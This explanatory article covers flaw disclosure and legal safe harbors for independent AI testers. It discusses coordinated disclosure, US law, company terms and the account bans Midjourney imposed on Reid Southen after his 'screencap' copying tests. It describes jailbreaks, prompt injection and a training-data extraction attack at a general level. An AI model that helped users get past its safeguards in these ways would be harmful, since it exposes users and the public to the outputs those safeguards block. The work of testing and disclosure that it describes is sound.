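# Flaw Disclosure and Legal Safe Harbor for Independent AI Testers

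## How outsiders report software flaws, and why AI systems fit the procedure badly

Flaw disclosure is the practice of telling a system's maker, and eventually the public, about a fault in it. Software security has had this practice for decades, with its own deadlines, numbering scheme and referees, but AI adopted it late. People outside the AI companies (academics, journalists, artists, security professionals, curious customers) test the models those companies release and find faults, including ways to extract private data, biased or libelous output, and instructions for self-harm. But the tests often break the rules of the service, so testers can lose their accounts and might even be sued. Even testers who don't face these risks may find no obvious place to send their results. In March 2024 researchers asked the AI companies for two protections: a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not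 to sue testers who follow published rules, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The legal safe harbor comes from software security, as do most of the reporting procedures that AI researchers have since tried to borrow.

Writers disagree about who counts as a third-party auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, sorts audits by the auditor's tie to the developer. The developer's staff carry out first-party audits, contractors such as the big consulting firms carry out second-party audits, and organizations with no contractual relationship to the developer carry out third-party audits. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body that someone has engaged to do an audit, usually against a fixed standard, and the exposés of journalists, academics and nonprofits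 are not conventionally audits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, apply the term even to evaluators whom the companies invite, but warn of a conflict of interest when a company picks its own examiner. Legally, a tester's position depends on the contract. An invited evaluator has permission to test, while a third-party tester, meaning someone who tests a system without a contract to do so, has only the terms of service that every customer accepts.

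### How coordinated disclosure works

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading private data, changing data without permission or taking the system offline. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds the vulnerability tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed time.

Suppose a researcher discovers that an unusual web request makes a certain router reveal its administrator password. The researcher writes down the model, the software version and the steps that reproduce the problem, and sends this privately to the manufacturer. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states where to send reports and what testing the company accepts. If the company also pays for reports, the program is called a bug bounty. The manufacturer's staff then try to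 reproduce the fault and decide how urgent it is, a step called triage. If the fault is real, they write and test a patch. On an agreed date, the manufacturer, the researcher or both publish an advisory. The patch protects a router only once its owner installs it, and CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats installation as a separate phase.

The publication date gives the researcher some leverage, because without one a vendor could leave a report unaddressed for years. The common period is 90 days. When researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, they reported it privately to OpenAI and published after 90 days. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes this sequence as standard practice. The AI security company HiddenLayer allows 60 days in its *Responsible disclosure policy*. The security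 firm VulnCheck allows 120 in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but only seven once attackers are already using the bug.

When a vendor does not answer, or the same bug affects products from many vendors, the researcher can turn to a disclosure coordinator, which receives reports and passes them to every affected party. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In October 2000 the center, then funded by the Defense Department, announced that it would publish every vulnerability report within 45 days whether or not a patch existed (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule. The center reasons that people who see no responsible route to publication often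 feel they must go public alone to force the vendor to act. It also considers 45 days already hard for a large organization to meet, and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

A report reaches CERT/CC through VINCE, a web platform where the reporter, the vendors and the center's analysts can all follow a case. The center promises a response within three days. The analysts check the report and decide whether to accept it, and they turn down some valid ones because the severity is low or staff time is short. If they accept it, they try to reach the vendor, and the 45 days start with the first attempt at contact. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and privately warn "downstream" vendors, which build the faulty component into their own products. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends a reminder and then publishes a security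 advisory, which it calls a Vulnerability Note. The reporter and the vendor usually see the draft a week or two before publication. Reporters who use the service leave the final decision on what CERT/CC publishes to the center, but they can publish independently at any time.

During disclosure, the bug usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, manages the CVE catalog, which dates from 1999. It authorizes other organizations, many of them vendors, to issue numbers for their own products, and it settles disputes. CERT/CC issues the number when no affected vendor can or will. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then adds a list of affected products, a code for the type of weakness and a severity score, so that a hospital, for example, can check whether its machines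 have the bug.

Cattell and colleagues report that US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

AI is now changing disclosure deadlines. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest, for reports it makes from January 1, 2027. The company also plans to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence from a maintainer, instead of 30. It argues that the old norms were based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that two people seldom found the same bug independently. Models now help write the fixes, and if one model can find a bug, another probably can too. The limit remains seven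 days for bugs that attackers are already exploiting, and Anthropic will negotiate longer windows for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

Here, though, the AI company finds the flaws and reports them to the people who maintain other software. The new deadlines do nothing for someone who finds a flaw in Claude, Anthropic's own model.

### What a tester risks under United States law

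A Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic guide for security researchers (2024) lists eight areas of US law that can cause them trouble, including defamation, trade secrets and export controls. Three of the eight matter most to someone testing an AI system over the internet.

The most immediate legal risk is breach of contract. An AI company's terms of service include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and outputs. The policy usually prohibits far more than the law does, and it forbids users to coax the model into producing various undesirable things, which is what a safety tester tries to do. Courts are less likely to enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms than negotiated agreements, and they generally don't enforce them against someone who had no meaningful notice of them. According to the Clinic, lack of notice is harder for an account holder to argue. Prominent AI models, unlike search engines, require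 an account, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so AI testers can rarely use this defense.

According to the Clinic, companies more often respond to a breach by disabling the account than by suing, because damages for a minor breach tend to be small, lawsuits are expensive, and suing an individual looks bad. A company may still occasionally sue at a loss to deter others or keep an embarrassing story quiet. Even a company that invites reports through a bug bounty can sue the person who sends one, unless the program includes a commitment not to take legal action.

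The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, is more frightening because it carries criminal as well as civil penalties. Its broadest provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information. A victim can sue on a plausible claim of at least $5,000 in harm, and some courts have counted the cost of investigating the intrusion toward that amount. For years prosecutors could argue that breaking a website's terms of service was unauthorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a man whose job entitled him to search a database did not exceed his authorized access when he searched it for a purpose his employer did not allow.

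On that reading, a tester who logs in with a valid account and asks a chatbot for something the usage policy forbids has probably not violated the Act, whether or not the request breaches the contract. The tester's legal position is weaker if the test extracts material that no customer should see, such as another user's conversations, or if the tester continues after the company sends a cease-and-desist letter. Some courts have treated such a letter, together with the terms of service, as withdrawing authorization. It is unsettled whether technical blocks have the same effect, so a tester who opens a second account after a suspension takes a larger legal risk than with the first, though nobody can say how much larger. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) called the application of the Act to attacks on machine-learning systems complex and confusing. *Van Buren* later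 cleared up part of the confusion.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Courts have counted CAPTCHAs and anti-cheating software in video games among such measures. The ban applies even to someone who infringes no copyright, and most courts have not accepted fair use, the usual defense in copyright cases. The section also bans distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, which could affect someone who publishes an automated attack kit.

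How far this applies to AI testing is debatable. A chatbot's refusals limit what the model writes, and calling them a lock on the program is a stretch. The Copyright Office reviews an exemption for good-faith security research every three years, but the 2021 version was plainly written with devices in mind. It covers work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the work. A hosted model runs on computers the tester has not acquired, so the exemption seems to depend on the company's permission, which a third-party tester lacks.

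### What the Justice Department promised in 2022

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The findings must be used mainly to make that class of machines or services, or the people who use them, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort a system's owner does not qualify. The department also said that breaking an access restriction in terms of service, such as a social network's ban on false names, does not by itself justify a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the Act. If the section objects, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General,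 whose approval they sometimes need.

The promise matters because researchers had reason to fear prosecution. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati describes a 2000 case in which the department charged a person who had found a vulnerability in an email system and reported it to the provider. Prosecutors dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed.

But the policy restrains only federal prosecutors. A company can still bring a civil suit under the Act, and states have their own anti-hacking laws, some of them broader, as the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected at the time. Courts need not follow the policy, and a later administration can withdraw it. EFF and the law firm WSGR were both concerned about the word "solely", since many researchers also want a bounty, a conference talk or a publication. Someone who keeps accessing a system after a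 clear cease-and-desist letter can still face charges, which EFF thought gave companies far too much power over their critics. WSGR's lawyers also suspected that the policy might make civil suits more likely, because it publicizes the government's view that the statute technically covers research. The department's website now labels the announcement as archived content, which does not by itself withdraw the policy.

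The policy's definition also leaves a gap for AI, because it concerns a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, or gives worse answers to one ethnic group, is not obviously looking for either. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the definition for their own proposal to include any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Most people who test chatbots are unlikely to face federal prosecution anyway. They are more likely to have their accounts closed, which the policy does not address.

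### Where AI systems strain the procedure

In AI, a flaw is any condition or behavior of a system that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This definition covers every vulnerability and many problems that are not vulnerabilities, such as an image generator drawing every doctor as a man, which neither leaks data nor causes a crash. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so flaws are judged against the developer's own documentation.

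The existing security procedure seems to work for leaks, because the outcome is what counts. If a command makes a system leak customer records, confidentiality has failed, whether the command was a malformed database query or a sentence in English. Vulnerabilities in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, have received CVE numbers in the ordinary way. But this reasoning does not help with the doctors, and neither did the early bounty programs that Cattell and colleagues describe. OpenAI's program dealt with faults in infrastructure, and Microsoft's excluded prompt injections (text that hijacks a model's instructions) unless they exposed privileged information from other users.

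Reports of flaws in AI systems are harder to triage than reports of ordinary software bugs. A router should never reveal its password, so one demonstration proves the bug, but a machine-learning system is expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to let some junk through, so a report that it misjudged a particular email is of little use; at most the vendor adds that email to the training data. Even thousands of missed emails may change nothing. A report becomes valuable when it gives an easy recipe for getting past the filter, because a spammer could follow it every time, and scheduled retraining may not be enough to stop it. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once. Between those extremes, somebody has to judge case by case whether a set of bad outputs is a flaw or part of the ordinary error rate, which is hard for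 a tester who sees only a few hundred outputs.

Some real filters have already been hard to fit into the CVE system. The first CVE number for a problem in a machine-learning model, CVE-2019-20634, went to a weakness in a product of the email-security company Proofpoint. An attacker could build a copy of the product's model and use it to find ways past the original. Cattell and colleagues did not consider this a straightforward vulnerability, because the attacker needs many sample emails and their scores. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a Vulnerability Note, but the bypass never received a CVE number. CERT/CC and the CVE program normally work in step, but here they reached different results on whether a fooled classifier belongs in the system.

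AI flaws are also harder to fix. The router's maker can change some lines of code and show that the old request now fails. An AI developer may have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or decide that it should no longer be used for that purpose. Often a fix only lowers the rate of bad outputs, and the flaw can return in the next version. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the evidence from each accepted report and use it to retest their models periodically. Ordinary software teams also retest old bugs, but the practice matters more for AI because each retraining can affect all of a model's behavior at once.

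A report on ordinary software names a version, which anyone can install to check the flaw. Most consumer AI models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot readily see the version and the developer can change it overnight. By the time triage staff try the tester's prompt, the output may have changed because someone repaired the fault, because an unrelated update hid it, or by chance, and the tester cannot tell which. CVE numbers for hosted services exist but are rare. Publishing a flaw is also somewhat less useful when the model is hosted. Router owners can respond to an advisory by installing a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install, and a reader who tries to confirm the finding after the repair will see nothing wrong.

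Disagreement over whether an output is wrong at all may be the deepest difficulty, and the two sides have conflicting incentives. Cattell and colleagues describe the systems that Facebook uses to police hate speech, spam and harassment, where models and human reviewers apply complex rules to billions of people. Someone can damage trust in a working system by collecting examples that look damning but show only the errors expected at that scale, perhaps to serve a political grievance. The company can leave a real fault in place by dismissing a sound report on the grounds that the system performs within its limits overall, a claim no outsider has the data to check. In ordinary software disclosure, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can publish it and let other people reproduce the bug. Publishing a charge of bias may only start an argument, so Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent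 panel to hear such disputes.

Finally, an AI flaw seldom belongs to one company. Many products run on the same few underlying models, and some attacks work on models from several developers, so a fault found in one system is often likely to exist in others. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's home at Carnegie Mellon, says that reporters tend to spot a problem in one model without checking all the vendors that might share it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, adds that reports often go to a single vendor. That vendor may repair its own product while the others stay exposed, and publication after 90 days then gives anyone the method to attack them. CERT/CC was built for bugs in shared components, and the institute now has an AI Security Incident Response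 Team to review reports of this kind. The coordinator is probably the part of the old procedure that carries over to AI best, provided that the tester knows it exists and that it will accept the flaw.

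## Terms-of-service bans and suspended accounts

AI companies that object to a test usually close the tester's account instead of suing. The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a visual artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023, while testing an early version of Midjourney V6, a subscription image generator, Southen found that brief prompts about commercial films easily produced images that looked copied from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, joined him for further tests.

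### Midjourney's film frames and Southen's four accounts

Marcus and Southen describe three rounds of tests in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. In the first, the prompts named a film such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and Midjourney returned images nearly identical to shots from well-known movies. To test whether a user could copy something without meaning to, they left film and character names out of the second round's prompts. Midjourney still drew recognizable versions of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. In the third round they tried to get whole film frames without asking for any particular one, and eventually found that the single word "screencap" was enough. Over two weeks they collected hundreds of recognizable characters from films and games. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, also drew trademarked characters that the prompts did not name. Other people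 reproduced the general effect within two days of the first report.

Marcus and Southen describe near-copies as existence proofs, which show that a model can copy but not how often or under what conditions. Because outputs vary, Marcus and Southen could not promise that the same prompt would give someone else the same picture. Even a rare copy may matter, though, because a customer who publishes a copied frame without recognizing it may be infringing copyright.

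Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day, according to Marcus. For a tester, that history is also the record of the experiment. Southen reported more results from a second account, and Midjourney banned that one too. He opened two more to finish the project and lost both. The company did not refund his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues add that Southen got no warning or justification, that the cost of such suspensions quickly reaches hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

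Marcus and Southen concluded that Midjourney was apparently trying to suppress their findings. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Midjourney might have closed the first account simply because it noticed one customer generating hundreds of film characters, and many services would treat the later accounts as ban evasion. Still, Southen was publishing the results under his own name, which people who want to pirate film stills rarely do.

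Just before Christmas, Midjourney also changed its terms to forbid customers from using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened legal action or a permanent ban. In another passage, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the terms warned customers whose knowing infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

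Longpre and colleagues read the change as a penalty for research into copyright. That reading goes a little beyond the clause, which does not mention research, and Marcus and Southen said only that readers might take it as discouraging such tests. But the ambiguity is a problem. Someone who types "screencap" to find out whether the model will copy a film frame could be said to be trying to produce an infringing image, or to be testing whether the company has already made infringement easy. Midjourney would decide which, at least at first. Meta's license for Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, instead ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

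Like Southen, a Midjourney customer named Boucher lost his account after going public. He told the Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted it less than 24 hours after an outlet published an article about an exploit he had found while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort". The outlet had asked Midjourney for comment and received no answer.

Disney and Universal later sued Midjourney for copyright infringement. Writing about the suit, the programmer Simon Willison said it was very easy to show that the service would draw protected characters such as Darth Vader from a short prompt. So Southen had found a flaw that mattered to some of the world's largest rights holders, and Midjourney had responded by banning him.

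### OpenAI's claim that the *New York Times* "hacked" ChatGPT

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. Its complaint included more than 100 pages of examples (Exhibit J) of OpenAI's software reproducing *Times* stories almost word for word. On February 26, 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, its lawyers wrote that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". They said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug that OpenAI had committed to fixing. OpenAI also argued that "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" had produced misleading evidence (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit*).

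The *Times* replied in March that it had simply given the model the first few words or sentences of its own articles. The newspaper complained that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as the wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

OpenAI's motion sought to dismiss only some of the claims, though Longpre and colleagues cite it as an attempt to get the lawsuit dismissed because research amounted to hacking. OpenAI used the hacking accusation mainly to discredit the examples. It had not challenged the central claim, that it copied articles to train its models, according to Axios' *NYT case against OpenAI and Microsoft can advance* (2025). "Hack" was a loose word for what the filing described, since typing prompts into a service from a valid account probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act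 after *Van Buren*.

OpenAI presented the *Times*'s tens of thousands of attempts as a sign of bad faith. Testers had good reason to notice this argument, because that number is ordinary in automated testing, where a program rewrites a prompt until one version works. The *Times* could afford lawyers to answer the charge, but a graduate student probably could not.

Judge Sidney Stein denied most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss in late March 2025 and issued an opinion on April 4. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein dismissed an unfair-competition claim and a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again on the second. He kept the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. Users were plausibly infringing, he found, based partly on widely publicized cases of copying and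 partly on Exhibit J, whose outputs OpenAI had blamed on hacking. At this early stage a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible, so the opinion did not decide whether the prompts were fair.

OpenAI has since made a better version of the argument in a brief of October 23, 2026. It said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. PayAuthors' summary of the brief, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), notes that these are one side's claims. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that as of November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling.

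If the figure is right, ordinary users seldom see copied articles. That is consistent with Exhibit J, which shows what the model can be made to do. A third-party tester with an ordinary account can establish that a flaw exists, but needs the company's logs to learn how common it is. The publishers' experts could estimate a rate because their clients were suing OpenAI.

### Warnings about a model's hidden reasoning

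In September 2024, OpenAI's new o1 model wrote out intermediate reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI showed users only part of that reasoning. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) reported that customers who asked about the rest risked a ban from ChatGPT. Some users complained of policy-violation errors after asking what they considered reasonable questions.

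A model's reasoning is useful to safety testers because it may show why the model gave a harmful answer. Competitors could presumably learn from it too, and OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop rival models. A single restriction can therefore both protect trade secrets and block a safety test, whatever the company's main purpose. A user who triggers the warning is unlikely to know which purpose applies.

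### What seven companies offered in early 2024

By then Longpre and colleagues had compared the policies of seven AI companies. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so Southen's is the only case outsiders can examine. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

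| Company | Protection for testers | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | Security research | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
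| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress testing, without an explicit legal promise | No | No |

Of the companies compared, only Inflection both gave some justification for suspending accounts and had an appeals process, but it offered testers no protection. OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbor only after reading an early draft of the comparison.

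Midjourney's place in the last column is hard to reconcile with Southen's case. Longpre and colleagues found evidence that the company had an appeals process, but they also cite his case when discussing suspensions without an opportunity to appeal. Perhaps the company had a formal process but did not apply it to him. The comparison was based on what companies published, so it is weak evidence of how they treated the people they suspended.

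Most of the protections covered only traditional security research, such as finding a way into another customer's account. They did not extend to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions) or to tests that elicit hate speech or misinformation. According to a summary that the Knight First Amendment Institute published alongside the researchers' letter, only a small group chosen by the companies had legal authorization to test deployed models for such flaws. Many developers expressed support for independent research in their documents but didn't state what conditions a test had to meet to comply with the usage policy.

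### How a ban works under the current terms

Suppose someone with an ordinary account wants to test whether Claude will give self-harm methods to a user who claims to be writing a novel. The tester has accepted Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which incorporate its *Usage Policy*. That policy forbids soliciting such methods. It also forbids intentionally bypassing the model's guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

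The company's Safeguards Team monitors use of its products. Real-time systems may block some outputs before the tester sees them, but under the policy, running into such a block does not by itself indicate a violation. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the tester, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. The tester cannot then do what Southen did, because the policy bars a banned person from opening a new account or using an existing one. It also bars anyone else from giving that person access, so a colleague who lends a login breaks the rules too.

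The threshold for these sanctions has dropped. In its June 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned that a user had violated the rules. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, from ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, records the same wording in an older version. Since November 12, 2026, the policy has required only a suspicion that a user "may have violated" it. Under this wording, a tester can lose an account on suspicion, though the change may make little difference in practice because automated detection is always probabilistic. The new text also adds a warning as the mildest response.

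In the same policy, Anthropic asks users to report outputs they think are inaccurate, biased or harmful, by email or with a button in the product. Someone who comes across the self-harm instructions by accident can report them without trouble, but someone who used a jailbreak to get them has to admit to breaking the rules to report them. The jailbreak report is likely to be more useful because it would include a repeatable method.

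People whose legitimate work resembles hacking or dangerous biology can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. Someone testing for bias or for bad advice about eating disorders would have to seek authorization another way.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, cover individual users of ChatGPT and contain three bans that affect testers. Users may not try to reverse engineer the models or discover their "underlying components", except where the law protects their right to do so. They also may not extract data or output automatically, or bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans.

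The ban on automation probably causes the most difficulty for testers who want to measure a flaw. A person can type a few hundred prompts by hand, but sending the tens of thousands needed to detect a rare failure takes a program. OpenAI's agreement for business customers, who connect their own software to its models, is looser because it allows data extraction "as permitted through the Services", but it still forbids bypassing safeguards. Testers can therefore automate some experiments through the business service, but the results may not apply to the ChatGPT app, which most people use and which has its own settings and filters.

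OpenAI may suspend or close an individual's account for breaking the terms or usage policies, when the law requires it, or if the person's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Read literally, the last condition could include embarrassing the company, although nothing indicates that OpenAI applies it that way. A user who thinks the company made a mistake can appeal through its support team. The terms do not promise a reason, a deadline or an outside reviewer, any of which would help a tester whose research had stopped.

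Since 2024, some companies have also published safe harbors that can lift part of the bans for testers who meet their conditions. The general terms still apply to everyone else, including people who don't know about the exceptions.

### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

The policy that took effect in November 2026 also added a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company means the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the rule to the company's interest in whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral consideration.

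A carelessly worded ban on cruelty to Claude could have ruled out a common kind of test. Testers may insult a chatbot for an hour to see whether it becomes abusive, or plead with it and threaten it until it gives up a rule. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the October 8 announcement, which exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and "model testing and research". The policy itself doesn't include this exemption, and only its word "needless" protects testers.

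Goa reports that enforcement relies on a tool that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, which lets the model end a conversation. Anthropic described this as a last resort that the vast majority of users would never encounter, but has published no figures on how often models use it. Losing a conversation harms a tester less than losing an account, though it could still cut short an experiment that depends on long exposure.

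This rule is more lenient toward research than the rule on jailbreaking, which requires testers to get permission beforehand. Anthropic evidently thinks it can distinguish research from pointless cruelty, at least in extreme cases. Distinguishing research from an attempt to get dangerous information is much harder.

### Why companies write the rules so broadly

The companies' best argument is that abuse and testing look the same to them. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent and someone testing whether the model provides them will send similar prompts, and both will rephrase after a refusal. The company sees the text, the account and perhaps a payment card. If it exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, malicious users would make the same claim, since anyone can. A ban on additional accounts has a similar justification, because someone could otherwise split a dangerous request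 among several accounts.

Longpre and colleagues accept much of this. They say the terms are meant to deter malicious actors and restrict research inadvertently, and that the main challenge for a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from malicious actors. They think trusted outsiders could solve this by vetting researchers in advance or reviewing suspensions afterward, as their letter requested. They also worry that honest testers avoid weaknesses that malicious users go on exploiting. Bans probably do harm honest testers more, because an academic may depend on a single account for several unrelated projects, while a determined abuser can simply replace a banned account. Midjourney's blocks on cards and email addresses would inconvenience both, however.

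Preventing abuse justifies some rules much better than others. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever receives it, so a company has reason to block the output first and ask about motives later. But a tester does little harm by generating a picture of Darth Vader or gathering evidence that a chatbot gives worse answers to one ethnic group. The harm there comes from the flaw reaching the public, and banning the tester does not prevent that. Yet the general terms apply the same sanctions to the tester in every case.

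It is also doubtful that a court would enforce all of these take-it-or-leave-it terms, but this gives testers limited protection. A company needs a court or an arbitrator to collect damages for a breach, but it can close an account by itself, leaving the suspended customer to start the dispute.

Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, a customer disputing a ban must first try to settle informally for up to 60 days. If that fails, the dispute usually goes to a single arbitrator unless the customer opted out within 30 days of creating the account, though small claims court is also possible. Payments are nonrefundable except where the law requires otherwise. The terms also cap OpenAI's total liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater. A tester on a cheap subscription could therefore recover roughly a year's fees at most, and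 might not get the account back even after winning.

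## The March 2024 letter and its two safe harbors

On March 5, 2024, a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. According to the journalist Lucas Mearian, researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford drafted the letter and sent it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported over 100 signatories two days later, and the number eventually passed 350. The signatories included the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Deb Raji, a Mozilla fellow.

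The letter went out with the 23-author paper by Longpre and colleagues, which contained draft promises that the companies might make. Most of the 23 worked at universities, and a few at nonprofits such as the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). Reid Southen, whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned, was the only author listed without an institution.

Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, summarize the letter in three points: the public needs independent evaluation of powerful AI systems, company policies can discourage it, and companies should therefore offer basic protections and fairer access. The complaint about access was directed at the programs through which companies let selected researchers test their models. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an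 applicant get in, while others might never hear back. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and with people they knew, so it shows only how selection looked from outside.

The signatories had some leverage because several of the companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre judged in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that few had lived up to the pledge.

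### Earlier proposals for social media and AI testing

The idea came mainly from research on social media. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and academics could collect data automatically and set up research accounts, if they worked in the public interest and protected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

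The effect of that refusal became clear two years later. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a browser plug-in, Ad Observer, that collected the advertisements Facebook showed to consenting users. In the fall of 2020 Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter. When they declined to disable the plug-in, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from its own tools for studying political advertising.

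In January 2022 the institute turned to legislation with a draft bill that would have removed civil and criminal liability for collecting certain information from social media platforms, if the project aimed to inform the public, protected users and did not burden the service. Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the text almost word for word into their own draft, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

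Under the bill, a platform could still use technical barriers to block a researcher but could not sue one who got past them while following the rules. The institute thought this was tolerable because many journalists work on a small scale and can get around such barriers. AI testers are in a weaker position because a chatbot's answers appear only to the account that asked for them, while posts on many social media sites are public. A company can therefore end the research by closing the account, so the AI researchers asked for a second protection, covering accounts.

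They also drew on the security industry. The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that lobbies for friendlier laws on security testing, urged governments in a December 2023 statement to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". (Red teaming here means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The council also thought that software security norms, such as giving a vendor time to fix a flaw and not retaliating against the person who reported it, should eventually apply to misbehaving AI. Its parent organization, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, had already raised the legal problem after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In the center's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra noted that existing protections for security research might not cover someone who gets a model to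 produce discriminatory or abusive text.

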